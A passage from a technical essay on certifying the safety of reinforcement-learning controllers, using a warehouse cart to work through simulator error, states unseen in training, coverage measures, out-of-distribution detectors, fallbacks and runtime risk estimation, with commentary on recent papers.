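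Errors in the physics are harder to remove. Suppose that at each step, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most η, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than that. Imagine a simulated and a real cart that start in the same state. One can match their random outcomes so that they separate with a probability of at most η per step, and therefore at most Hη in H steps. Only runs in which they separate can end differently, so

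|p_sim − p_real| ≤ Hη.

The cart makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Guaranteeing an error below 10⁻⁹ per hour this way would require η below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which no measurements on a warehouse floor could establish. The bound is pessimistic because many model errors don't affect collisions, but a developer who wants to rely on a smaller figure has to show which errors are harmless.

A missing condition can do even more damage. Suppose the simulator, which has only dry floors, gives a contact probability of one in a million approaches. In service, one approach in 1,000 is on a wet floor with b = 0.5 m/s², where an agent that starts to brake at 2.2 m always hits the wall from full speed. The real contact probability is

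0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001,

about a thousand times the estimate. Billions of further dry runs would not change this.

The simulated rate can still show that one policy is worse than another under the same conditions, and it is the first term in the sum above. The second term depends on how often the cart leaves the modelled conditions and how often it then fails, and both numbers must come from outside the simulator. Observers can estimate the first number without risking a collision, by recording the state of the floor. If they find no wet floor in 3,000 independent approaches, the probability of a wet floor is at most about 0.1%. Until somebody tests the cart on a wet floor, the cautious value for the second number is 1, so the developers can't claim a contact probability below about 0.1%, however good the simulated results are. If tests behind a soft barrier then show contact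 in at most one wet approach in ten, the bound falls to about 0.01%.

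## Unseen states: what training leaves out

Nearly all of the cart's risk in that last calculation came from the one approach in 1,000 made on a wet floor, and no simulated run had included a wet floor. An unseen state is one the agent never visited in training, or visited too rarely to learn from. The policy still produces a command in such a state, with no sign of whether any experience supports it.

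Training can miss a state for four different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Why training missed the state | Example for the cart | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It lies inside the ODD, but no run happened to reach it | A 200 kg load, worn brakes and a start half a metre from a shelf, all at once | Start training and test runs there |
| It lies outside the ODD, though people could foresee it | A wet floor in the loading bay | Keep the cart away from it, detect it in operation, or extend the ODD and train for it |
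| The agent's own behaviour leads to it | Brakes that overheat after an hour of hard stops | Run the frozen policy for whole shifts and retrain on the states it reaches |
| The chosen state variables cannot express it | Forklift forks that stick out below the beam of the distance sensor | Add a variable, and a sensor that measures it |

The hot brakes are easy to miss because each simulated run lasts one delivery and starts with cold brakes. A test driver who brakes gently would never heat them, so hot brakes wouldn't appear in the driver's logs either.

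The sensor measures 3 m to the forklift's body, but the tips of the forks are only 1.8 m away. Training covered a gap of 3 m thousands of times, so this state looks familiar in any count of gaps and speeds. More runs in the same simulator can't reveal the forks, so somebody has to walk through the warehouse and notice them.

The same condition can move to another row when the description changes. For example, a wet floor belongs in the last row if nobody listed grip as a variable.

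### The states a policy visits

Suppose runs last H steps. The visitation distribution of a policy π is the average share of those steps that the agent spends in each state:

d_π(s) = (1/H) × [P(s₀ = s) + P(s₁ = s) + … + P(s_{H−1} = s)].

For a continuous quantity such as the gap, s stands for a small range of values. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, write the probability of a whole run as

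P(s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, π(s₀)) × P(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) × …

The starting states, the policy and the world's response all appear in this product, so a change in any of them shifts the distribution.

The cart retrained to brake later and the one loaded beside a shelf, both mentioned earlier, reach unseen states. A change in the world has the same effect even if the policy and the starting states stay fixed. With good brakes, a cart that starts braking from 2 m/s when it is 2.2 m from the wall is moving at 1.26 m/s when it is 1 m away, but with weaker brakes that slow it at 0.8 m/s², it is still moving at 1.44 m/s at that point. An agent trained only with good brakes has never been moving that fast 1 m from the wall.

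Small changes to a policy also compound over a run. If a retrained policy gives a different command in 1% of steps, the share of runs that have left their old course after 100 steps, or ten seconds on the cart, can reach 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Developers therefore can't use the old policy's logs to show which states the new one will visit.

### Why rare dangers get little practice

Suppose a state arises in one run in 100,000, and the agent always hits the wall when it does. If hitting the wall loses 100 points, learning to brake correctly there would raise the average reward by 0.001 points per run. Ordinary variation between runs hides a gain that small. The network also uses the same weights for every state, so updates from the other 99,999 runs may undo whatever the agent learned from its one accident. And as the agent improves, it reaches dangerous states less often, so it has fewer chances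 to practise recovering from them.

Ghaffari (2024) points out in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* that, in theory, learning converges to the best policy only after infinitely many interactions. Real training has to stop, and by then the agent has observed only the most probable scenarios.

Developers can get around this with a simulator, which they can reset to any state it can represent. For the cart, they might start many runs at 2 m/s with 2.05 to 2.2 m to the wall, where only immediate full braking prevents a collision. Starts inside H-1 are less useful because the collision is already unavoidable, so the agent can learn little beyond reducing its impact speed.

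People can choose such states by hand for a cart, but not for a complicated machine. Ghaffari's method, SymSeed, finds them in the simulator's program code:

1. A tool runs one step of the simulator with symbols in place of numbers. At every "if" in the code it follows both branches and records the condition for each.
2. A solver finds a concrete state that satisfies each set of conditions.
3. The method adds small random variations to those states and starts training runs from them.

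If the cart's simulator contains a branch for contact, the tool will find a state one step before contact, no matter how rarely ordinary runs reach one.

Ghaffari tested SymSeed with four learning algorithms on Safari Car, in which a car must build up momentum to climb two steep slopes. With its best mixture of seeded and unseeded starts, each algorithm earned more reward and succeeded more often than with no seeded starts. But adding more seeded starts did not consistently help, and seeding did not always widen exploration. One algorithm visited about 159,000 different states without seeding, 195,000 with 20% seeded starts and 145,000 with only seeded starts. A mixture seems sensible, but the experiments measured reward and success, not the failure rate from rare states, which a certifier would still want.

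A worked example in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports collecting targeted data. It starts with 5,000 recorded runs of an agent that acted at random. To judge a different policy from these runs, the developers give more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. A few records then carry most of the weight, and the data fail all three coverage checks. Adding only 200 runs near the poorly covered states lets the data pass and triples the effective sample size (the equivalent number of equally weighted records) to 312.

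Resetting a simulator to dangerous states has two limits. The failure rate measured from these starts differs from the rate in service, so developers must reweight it, as in importance sampling. They also can't reset the simulator to a wet floor if it has no variable for floor wetness.

### Measuring coverage

One check is to divide the state space into cells and count how many the runs visited. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes several versions for reinforcement learning. State boundary coverage measures whether tests reach the edges of the state space. K-multisection coverage divides the space into equal sections and counts those that the tests enter. State-action coverage counts pairs of states and actions.

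The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 12 variables and ten bins for each, there are 10¹², or a trillion. The forest drone trained for 20 million time steps, so even if every step had landed in a new cell, it would have visited only 0.002% of them.

Testers can count combinations of fewer variables instead. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, with 100 cells each, so pairwise coverage needs 6,600 cells. Triples need 220,000. Twenty million steps could cover either, but a set of runs can cover every pair without ever combining a heavy load, worn brakes and a short gap.

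The 0.002% figure makes coverage look worse than it is, because many cells are physically impossible and others hardly ever occur. A high percentage can also mislead if the state and action ranges are taken from what the agent explored during training, an approach the survey describes. If the cart trained at up to 1.5 m/s, tests can score 100% on such a measure without a single run at 2 m/s.

One visit marks a whole cell as covered, but a cell can also contain both states where the agent can avoid a crash and states where it can't. If the cart's gap and speed are divided into ten equal bins each, all gaps from 1 to 2 m and speeds from 1.8 to 2 m/s fall in one cell. From 1.9 m and 1.8 m/s, the cart can stop with 0.28 m to spare. From 1.1 m and 2 m/s, it hits the wall at 1.34 m/s or faster, whatever the agent does.

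Ghaffari's other method, SymPar, draws the boundaries where the simulator's behaviour changes. For a braking car it produced 81 regions, some with curved edges that relate position to speed, as the cart's stopping distance does. In a simple maze, the number of regions stayed at 33 when the grid grew from 100 cells to a million. These regions are a much better basis for counting than equal bins, but they come from the simulator's code, so they miss whatever it leaves out.

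### How much probability is still unseen?

A certifier cares less about the number of unvisited cells than about how often the cart will enter one. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses this:

unseen probability ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of states that occurred exactly once.

If each observation is removed from the record in turn, f₁ of the n observations will have a state that does not appear among the rest, so each of those would have been new. For example, if staff record the floor, load, lighting and type of obstacle for 2,000 deliveries chosen at random over a year, and 30 combinations occur only once, then about 30/2,000, or 1.5%, of future deliveries should involve a combination that nobody has recorded.

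The estimate is rough for small probabilities. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of observations. For 2,000 deliveries, that is an error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Reducing the worst-case error to 0.01 points would take 61 million deliveries. The estimate is zero if no combination occurred exactly once, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that nothing is missing. It also notes that no estimator works for every possible distribution.

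All of this assumes independent samples from real operation, but a controller's readings are far from independent. During a ten-minute delivery on a dry floor, the cart logs 6,000 readings with the same floor and load. No combination of floor and load occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero after a single delivery.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) analyses this failure with a "sticky" chain that usually stays where it is. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely conditions, and at each step the chain draws a new one with probability 0.001. In 100,000 readings, just under three hours on the cart, it encounters about 100 conditions. The unseen conditions hold about 99% of the probability, yet the Good-Turing estimate of that share averages at most 0.1%.

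They fix this by comparing each reading only with readings outside a window around it. The squared error then shrinks roughly in proportion to the mixing time divided by n, where the mixing time is the number of steps until the chain's state barely depends on where it started. In the example this is 500 to 2,000 steps, so the 100,000 readings are equivalent to perhaps 50 to 200 independent ones. For the cart, it's simpler to count one record per delivery, or per day if conditions last that long. If the loading bay is wet only in autumn, no method can detect that from a summer log.

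Good-Turing also assumes that the samples come from the distribution the controller will face in deployment. If they come from a simulator, it estimates how much of the simulator remains unseen, rather than how much of the real environment. Real logs from an older policy have a similar problem for any state that depends on how the agent drives.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to states that training visited too rarely. Their measure is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ samples, where τ is the number of samples that developers consider enough. A failure probability then splits into two parts:

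F = (1 − B) × F_supported + B × F_blind,

where B is the blind-spot mass. If B is 1.5% and nobody has evidence about F_blind, the developers can't claim a failure probability below 1.5%, for the same reason as with the untested wet floor.

Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five samples, both for 1,674 recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. They regard the agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use. This seems too strong, because the result depends heavily on how finely the states are described. When they divided another set of motion recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 states, the blind-spot mass rose with each finer division. With a fine enough description, every recording is unique and the figure approaches 100%. They also calculated the reported figures from observed frequencies,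 which assign zero probability to any state that never occurred. The figures therefore leave out the probability of wholly unseen states, which Good-Turing is designed to estimate.

### What people know and what the agent has practised

The car industry sorts scenarios by what engineers know about them. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even though no part is faulty. It calls a condition that sets off hazardous behaviour a triggering condition, and the wet floor would be one. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains the standard's four scenario areas, which also fit the cart.

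| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a normal approach on a dry floor | Area 2: a wet floor that the analysts have listed |
| Unknown | Area 4: a new lamp that turns out not to disturb the sensor | Area 3: the forklift forks, before anyone notices them |

Engineers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios (area 2) one by one and change the design until the risk from each is acceptable. For the unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), they need statistical evidence that these are rare enough. A scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when a test uncovers it, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes for a pedestrian braking system.

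The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Moving fifty unusual but harmless-looking scenarios out of area 3 may reduce risk less than finding one wet loading bay. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard doesn't provide a measure of the hazardous set either, though it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

A developer needs to list unknown hazards separately from states unseen in training, because "unknown" refers to what people know and "unseen" to what the agent has encountered. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which discusses an earlier version of the standard, gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of unknown and unsafe, and inputs outside the ODD as an example of known and unsafe. However, analysts may know all about wet floors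 even if the agent has never trained on one. The agent may also have braked late thousands of times in training without anybody noticing, so a behavior that was common in training can still be unknown to the engineers.

Knowing a scenario also includes knowing how often it occurs. The standard requires engineers to consider whether a triggering condition is more likely in situations where it can do harm. Rain, for instance, may wet the loading bay and also drive people inside. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only data from customers' own vehicles can give representative frequencies.

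Area 3 has no good substitute for real-world testing. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for reducing test driving in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. All the methods had gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. This is to be expected, since a simulator contains only the conditions its developers put in.

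### Practice at the edge of the safe region

Prashant and Easwaran try to find the states where more training would help most, within the conditions a simulator includes. Under their guarantee, a policy is "approximately" safe if the probability of a violation is at most ε, and "probably" so if this bound holds with confidence 1 − δ.

The method works in two phases:

1. They train an agent in the usual way for 100,000 runs. A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each image of the simulation into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from it. Similar states get similar numbers.
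2. They record N runs of the trained policy and label each whole run safe or unsafe.
3. From these runs they fit two boundaries, called barrier certificates, in the space of compressed states. One encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region and the other a generous estimate.
4. States between the boundaries are "tentatively unsafe". The method generates more states close to them and finds the starting states whose runs pass through such places.
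5. The agent trains for another 100,000 runs from those starting states, and the researchers calculate the bounds again.

The bounds rest on an existing theorem about decisions based on sampled scenarios. Let k be the number of runs that violate the constraint and m the number of adjustable parameters in the boundary. The violation probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

C(k+m−1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ,

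where the sum runs from i = 0 to k+m−1 and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum is the probability of seeing that few violations if the true rate were ε. The factor in front allows for the choice of which runs to set aside when fitting the boundary.

Prashant and Easwaran then use a shorter formula for ε:

ε ≥ [k + m − 1 + √(2(k+m−1) ln(1/δ))] / N.

This formula, as printed, gives a bound that is too low. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.001, m = 2 and no violations, it gives 0.47%, whereas the theorem requires 0.92%. At 0.47%, the left side of the theorem's condition is about 0.05, which means 95% confidence rather than 99.9%. The published bounds come from this formula, so they are probably somewhat too low.

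The experiments used the standard simulations CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and Ant, in which a four-legged robot walks. N was 1,000 and δ was 0.001. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the violation probability.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| Second phase, ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Second phase, random disturbances | 12% to 51% | 12% to 51% |
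| Second phase, best rival method (adversarial curriculum) | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
| Second phase, generated scenarios | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

The agents trained on generated scenarios also earned almost as much reward as the best of the others. The comparison with random disturbances is the most useful result for a developer. Disturbing the simulator at random left the upper bound at about one in two, while choosing the starting states carefully reduced it to less than one in five.

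These are still very high rates for anything dangerous, far above the 0.3% that 1,000 clean runs would support.

The guarantee also depends on three assumptions. The first two are that every starting state is safe and that the cautious region lies inside the generous one. These are reasonable, since developers can remove a bad starting state and fit both boundaries to the same runs. The third is that the sampled runs represent the runs in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption "trivial", although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the problems to solve. The assumption fails if, for example, the floor is wet in deployment but was dry in the sampled runs. The second phase also changes the starting states, so a certifier should check that the final bounds came from starting states like those in deployment.

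The autoencoder cannot generate a feature that is absent from its training images. It might generate an unusually fast approach at a short gap, because those images show speed and distance, but it has no basis for generating a wet floor if every floor in them was dry.

### From sampled states to the whole ODD

Suppose a developer reports that the cart stopped safely from every state in a large test, and concludes that it is safe throughout the ODD. Spelled out, the inference needs five premises:

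1. The cart stopped safely from every sampled state.
2. Every state in the ODD lies close to a sampled one.
3. Runs that start close together end with similar margins.
4. The margin at each sampled state is larger than the possible change between it and its unsampled neighbours.
5. The simulator and its variables describe the real ODD.

The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a policy begins full braking as soon as the gap to the wall is below 2.15 m. Testers start the cart at 2 m/s from gaps of 2.1 m to 9.9 m, in 0.2 m increments. The cart covers 0.2 m per step, so every run reaches 2.1 m, starts braking and stops 0.1 m short of the wall. But from 2.16 m, just 6 cm farther back than a safe start, the cart coasts for one step, starts braking at 1.96 m and hits the wall at 0.28 m/s.

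A smoothness bound can rule this out where one exists. If the final margin changes with the starting state at a rate of at most L, and every state lies within a distance r of a sample, then a margin above L × r at every sample guarantees a positive margin at every state. For a cart that always brakes fully at once on a dry floor, the margin is d − v²/2, which changes by 1 m per metre of gap and by at most 2 m per m/s of speed. With samples every 0.1 m and every 0.1 m/s, every state is within 0.05 of a sample in each variable, so its margin differs from that sample's by at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15 m. About 2,000 samples with margins above 0.15 m would cover every gap up to 10 m and every speed up to 2 m/s, except for states near the wall, where the margin is smaller and the samples must be denser.

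A policy that switches between coasting and braking has no such L, because a tiny change in the gap can delay braking by a whole step. For a smooth network, multiplying together the largest amplification in each layer gives a bound, but it is often far above the network's real sensitivity. The bound also grows over time. If each step can enlarge a difference by 5%, 100 steps can enlarge it by a factor of 131. Sampling ten values of each of 12 variables again produces a trillion combinations.

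Reachability analysis checks sets of states instead of single states. A program starts with a box, such as all gaps d from 2.0 to 2.2 m and speeds v from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s, and calculates limits on the commands the network could give for any state in the box. If a neuron computes 2d − 3v, for example, its value lies between 2 × 2.0 − 3 × 1.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 2.2 − 3 × 1.0 = 1.4. The program carries these limits through every layer, applies the equations of motion to get a box of possible next states, and repeats. If no box ever includes contact, the cart is safe from every state in the first box, including those that nobody sampled. The analysis can replace the second, third and fourth premises, and it would find the bad start at 2.16 m.

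But the boxes grow. Simple limits treat gap and speed as independent, so a box soon includes combinations that no real run produces, such as the shortest gap with the highest speed. Once a box touches the wall, the program can't distinguish a real collision from an artefact. Smaller boxes help, but halving them in all 12 variables multiplies their number by 4,096. Exact methods avoid the artefacts by considering which neurons are active. A network the size of the air traffic agent's, with 128 hidden neurons that can each be on or off, has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns of active neurons. Few of these occur within one small box, but the number that occur rises quickly as the box or the network grows.

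Senczyszyn and colleagues describe formal verification of neural policies as severely limited in scale and usually dependent on simplified policies. Prashant and Easwaran add that such methods require a model of how the world responds, and that learning an accurate enough one becomes impractical in complex environments. The analysis is feasible and worth asking for when the system is a cart with two inputs, known equations and a small network. But it isn't even clear how to write down the set of all images of a warehouse for an agent that steers by camera.

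Neither technique covers the fifth premise. A proof for a range of b doesn't apply on a floor where b is outside that range, and the worst-case calculation for a robust MDP has the same limit. Developers can widen the range to include the wet floor, but there is no range they could widen to include the forklift forks.

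## Detecting unseen states in operation

Tests and proofs can't cover conditions that nobody modelled, so developers also install monitors, programs that check for such conditions while the machine runs. This is usually called out-of-distribution detection, a term that covers several different checks. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues note in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that earlier studies had not agreed on what the term means for reinforcement learning.

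### Three monitors

| Monitor | What it computes | Catches the wet floor when | Misses it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Whether each measured condition lies within its declared limits | A moisture sensor detects water | The ODD requires dry floors, but the cart has no sensor for moisture or grip |
| Observation monitor | How far the current readings are from those in the training data | The cart is still moving at 1.67 m/s with 1 m to go, which good brakes would have prevented | The cart is 5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, as on any dry floor |
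| Model monitor | How far the measured next state is from the predicted one | The cart has braked fully for three steps and slowed too little | The cart is coasting, so its motion reveals nothing about grip |

The three steps in the last row follow from the cart's specification. On a dry floor, the weakest permitted brakes reduce the speed by 0.24 m/s in three steps. Each speed reading may be off by 0.02 m/s, so the measured drop is at least 0.20 m/s. On the wet floor, the true drop is 0.15 m/s, so the measured drop is at most 0.19 m/s. After two steps, the ranges still overlap.

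The ODD and observation monitors can disagree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign despite enough images, and an observation monitor is then unlikely to help because the sign resembles the training data.

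All three monitors miss the forklift forks below the sensor beam, since even the gap shrinks exactly as predicted until the cart hits them.

### How detectors calculate a score

A detector gives each step a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a reading x is from the average reading μ, taking account of how much the variables normally vary and how they vary together:

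z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose the gap averages 5 m with a standard deviation of 2.5 m, the speed averages 1.6 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and the two are uncorrelated. For a cart 1 m from the wall at 1.67 m/s, the score is 1.6² + 0.14², or about 2.6. A threshold that 5% of normally distributed readings exceed would be 6.0, so there is no alarm. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest recorded reading, would do better, because even the weakest permitted brakes slow the cart to 1.44 m/s by that point.

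This method assumes that the recorded readings come from the frozen policy. Early in training, the agent probably hit the wall at every possible speed. If the developers include those attempts in the reference data, the method will not flag 1.67 m/s at 1 m from the wall as unseen.

Ensemble disagreement uses several networks that predict the next state, each trained on a different sample of the data. The score is the variance of their predictions, which tends to be high where data were scarce. On the wet floor, the networks may all predict that one step of braking will reduce the speed from 2 to 1.90 m/s. The score is then close to zero even though the cart is moving at 1.95 m/s, because the calculation doesn't use the measured result.

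A learned dynamics model can detect unseen states by comparing the next state it predicts with the one measured. Haider, Roscher and colleagues introduced the best-known version, PEDM, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Each network in an ensemble predicts a probability distribution for the next state, and PEDM draws samples from these distributions. The score is the squared distance from the measured next state to the closest sample. Using the closest sample prevents one network's error from triggering an alarm, but it can also hide a fault. If weak braking leaves the measured speed at 1.95 m/s, a single sample near that speed is enough to hide the weak braking.

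### What detection did for a robot arm

In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues studied whether such alarms would prevent accidents. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box, froze its policy and then changed the task in five ways. They counted dropping the box from more than 10 cm as an accident. There were no accidents in 100 runs of the unchanged task, but there were 30 when the box was 20 times heavier, the change most like the wet floor.

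One study compared a nearest-neighbour detector, a network that predicts several steps ahead, and PEDM. All three looked good and about equal by the usual measure, AUROC, with averages of about 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a random score from a disturbed run is higher than one from a normal run, so guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers then replayed each accident, freezing the arm one step earlier each time until the accident no longer happened. For the heavy box, the arm had to freeze an average of about 19 steps before the drop. If an alarm that comes too late to prevent the accident counts as a miss, PEDM caught 43% of the heavy-box accidents and the nearest-neighbour detector only 10%. Across all five changes, the three detectors' average catch rates were between 52% and 65%.

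The false-positive rates were 81% to 85%. These appear to be the share of disturbed runs that raised an alarm but ended without an accident, so they don't measure how often the detectors would interrupt normal work. They do show that unfamiliar situations are often harmless. With the heavy box, freezing the arm at each PEDM alarm would have failed to prevent about 17 of the 30 accidents and would have interrupted more than half of the 70 harmless runs.

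### Error rates in recent benchmarks

The largest recent comparison comes from Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Four of the results, averaged over all environments, are:

| Detector | False alarms per step if it misses 5% of faulty steps | Steps until the alarm, with about 5% false alarms per step |
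|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| PEDM | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 12.8% | 11.1 |

ACTI uses one network to predict the next state and another to reconstruct the previous one, then compares how well they do. It corrects this score for its normal value at each time step and averages over 20 steps. Its developers recommend dropping the second network, because the version without it raised the alarm slightly sooner and was no less accurate.

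Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for the cart. A ten-minute delivery has 6,000 steps, so it would trigger about 300 false alarms.

The averages also leave out changed dynamics, the kind of fault that matters most here. They cover only sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator, because no other faults met the study's test criteria in every environment. The best source on changed dynamics is an earlier benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), although it used only one policy, in a simulated moon lander.

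When a fault multiplied every movement of the lander by 2.2, PEDM distinguished faulty steps from normal ones better than seven other detectors. But it took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score in fault-free validation data. A detector based on statistics of recent readings took 27 steps.

Another fault changed the lander's motion only when the main engine fired, just as the wet floor affects the cart only when it brakes or accelerates. PEDM never raised an alarm for the lander fault. The best detector raised false alarms in 76% of normal steps when set to catch 95% of the faulty ones. In the later study, ACTI detected this kind of fault well in a simple video game, with an AUROC of about 0.90, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on a swinging two-link arm. A developer therefore can't assume that a published error rate will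 hold for a new machine.

Testers can also overrate a detector by comparing late, faulty steps with early, normal ones, because many scores change during a run even if nothing is wrong. In fault-free runs, 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault that the testers had only pretended to introduce. Both benchmarks avoid this error by comparing each faulty step with the same time step of a matching normal run.

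### The alarm must leave time to act

The cart must begin braking while the gap d is at least its stopping distance, v²/(2b). If it keeps its speed v until then, the time available for detection and response is

t_detect + t_respond ≤ d/v − v/(2b).

On the wet floor, at 2 m/s and 10 m from the wall, this gives 5 − 2 = 3 seconds. Stopping takes another 4 seconds. At 4.5 m, 0.25 seconds remain. The response takes up to 0.15 seconds (one time step plus the brake delay), which leaves 0.1 seconds for detection. A detector that needs 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds, must start at least 6.5 m from the wall.

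The model monitor fails this test if the agent first brakes at 2.2 m. The alarm is correct after three steps, but by then the cart is 1.62 m from the wall and needs 3.42 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.34 m/s with or without the alarm.

A short brake test would help. If the cart brakes fully for 0.3 seconds when it is 10 m from the wall, the same monitor detects the wet floor with 9.4 m left. The test adds a little time to each approach. It also checks only the floor under the wheels, so it misses a wet patch that covers just the last 5 m.

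### When stopping is itself dangerous

A detector needs a fallback, a safe action for the machine to take after an alarm. Stopping is the obvious fallback for the cart, but full braking after a false alarm on a dry floor can tip a tall load. Braking at 0.5 m/s² protects the load and stops the cart from 2 m/s within 4 m on either floor, so the time budget for the wet floor covers both cases.

If the cart is in front of a fire exit or in a forklift lane when the alarm comes, it could creep at 0.5 m/s to a marked bay, since at that speed it can stop within 0.25 m even on the wet floor. A simple hand-written controller should drive it, because the alarm means that the agent may no longer be reliable. A person could take over instead, but their reaction time then has to fit into the budget.

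Sometimes even an early alarm can't prevent an accident. In one of the robot-arm tests, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, however early the alarm came, because the box kept sliding across the table by itself. That task needed a different fallback, such as catching the box.

Developers also have to decide how the machine resumes work. The agent may never have practised starting half a metre from a shelf, so a fallback that stops a cart there can itself create an unseen state.

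### Keeping several models

Instead of trusting one environment model until an alarm, a controller can start with several. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this:

1. Developers prepare a set of candidate models, each with a mathematical proof of which actions are safe if that model is correct.
2. At each step, the agent may choose only actions that are safe under every remaining model.
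3. After the action, the program removes any model that is incompatible with what happened.

For the cart, the candidate models might be a dry floor with b of at least 0.8 m/s² and a wet floor with b = 0.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, the agent must initially allow for the wet floor and begin braking at 4.2 m. If three steps of test braking rule out the wet floor, it can wait until 2.7 m. One version of the algorithm favours safe actions that help distinguish the models, so it would favour test braking.

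Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never becomes unsafe if one of the candidate models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe under all remaining candidates. In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration commands. Their method had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, while an earlier method had 204.

The factor stayed constant within each run, but a warehouse floor can change during one. If the cart rules out the wet-floor model in a dry aisle and then enters a wet loading bay, it brakes too late. Fulton and Platzer restore all the models when a simulated car starts a new subtask, and the cart could do the same at the entrance to the bay.

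A more serious problem arises if no candidate model is accurate. On an oil patch with b = 0.3 m/s², five steps of braking would rule out both floors. The published algorithm then permits every action because there are no models left to check actions against. The safety proof excludes this case, but a real controller would have to treat an empty set of models as an alarm and start its fallback.

### Updating the risk while the machine runs

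A monitor's output can also feed a running estimate of risk. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, base theirs on a bow-tie diagram. Threats are on the left, a central event where control is lost is in the middle, and consequences are on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines may stop an accident from developing. If a threat occurs at rate R and the barriers fail independently in the current state s, the rate of the resulting event is

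R(event | s) = R(threat | s) × P(barrier 1 fails | s) × P(barrier 2 fails | s) × …

Suppose obstacles appear in front of the cart six times an hour. On a dry floor, the agent fails to brake in time once in 10,000 cases, and a separate emergency brake fails once in 100. The collision rate is 6 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 0.000006 per hour. If the floor is wet and both fail half the time, the rate is 1.5 per hour. A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), converts a rate λ into a probability over time t with 1 − e^(−λt). The probability of a collision during ten minutes on the wet floor is therefore 22%, high enough to justify starting the fallback.

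Hartsell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with monitors for blurred, blocked and unfamiliar camera images. Over 600 runs, the estimated risk correlated strongly with collisions, and each estimate took about 0.3 milliseconds to calculate. When the estimate exceeds a limit, the car can stop, and their fallback for an underwater vehicle is to surface.

Their barrier probabilities came from as few as 300 simulated scenes, which is too few to estimate the probability of rare failures. Their estimation rule, (failures + 1)/(scenes + 2), gives a failure probability of about 0.3% even if none of the 300 scenes ends in failure. They acknowledge that accidents were common in their prototypes and that production systems would need a more targeted search for rare ones.

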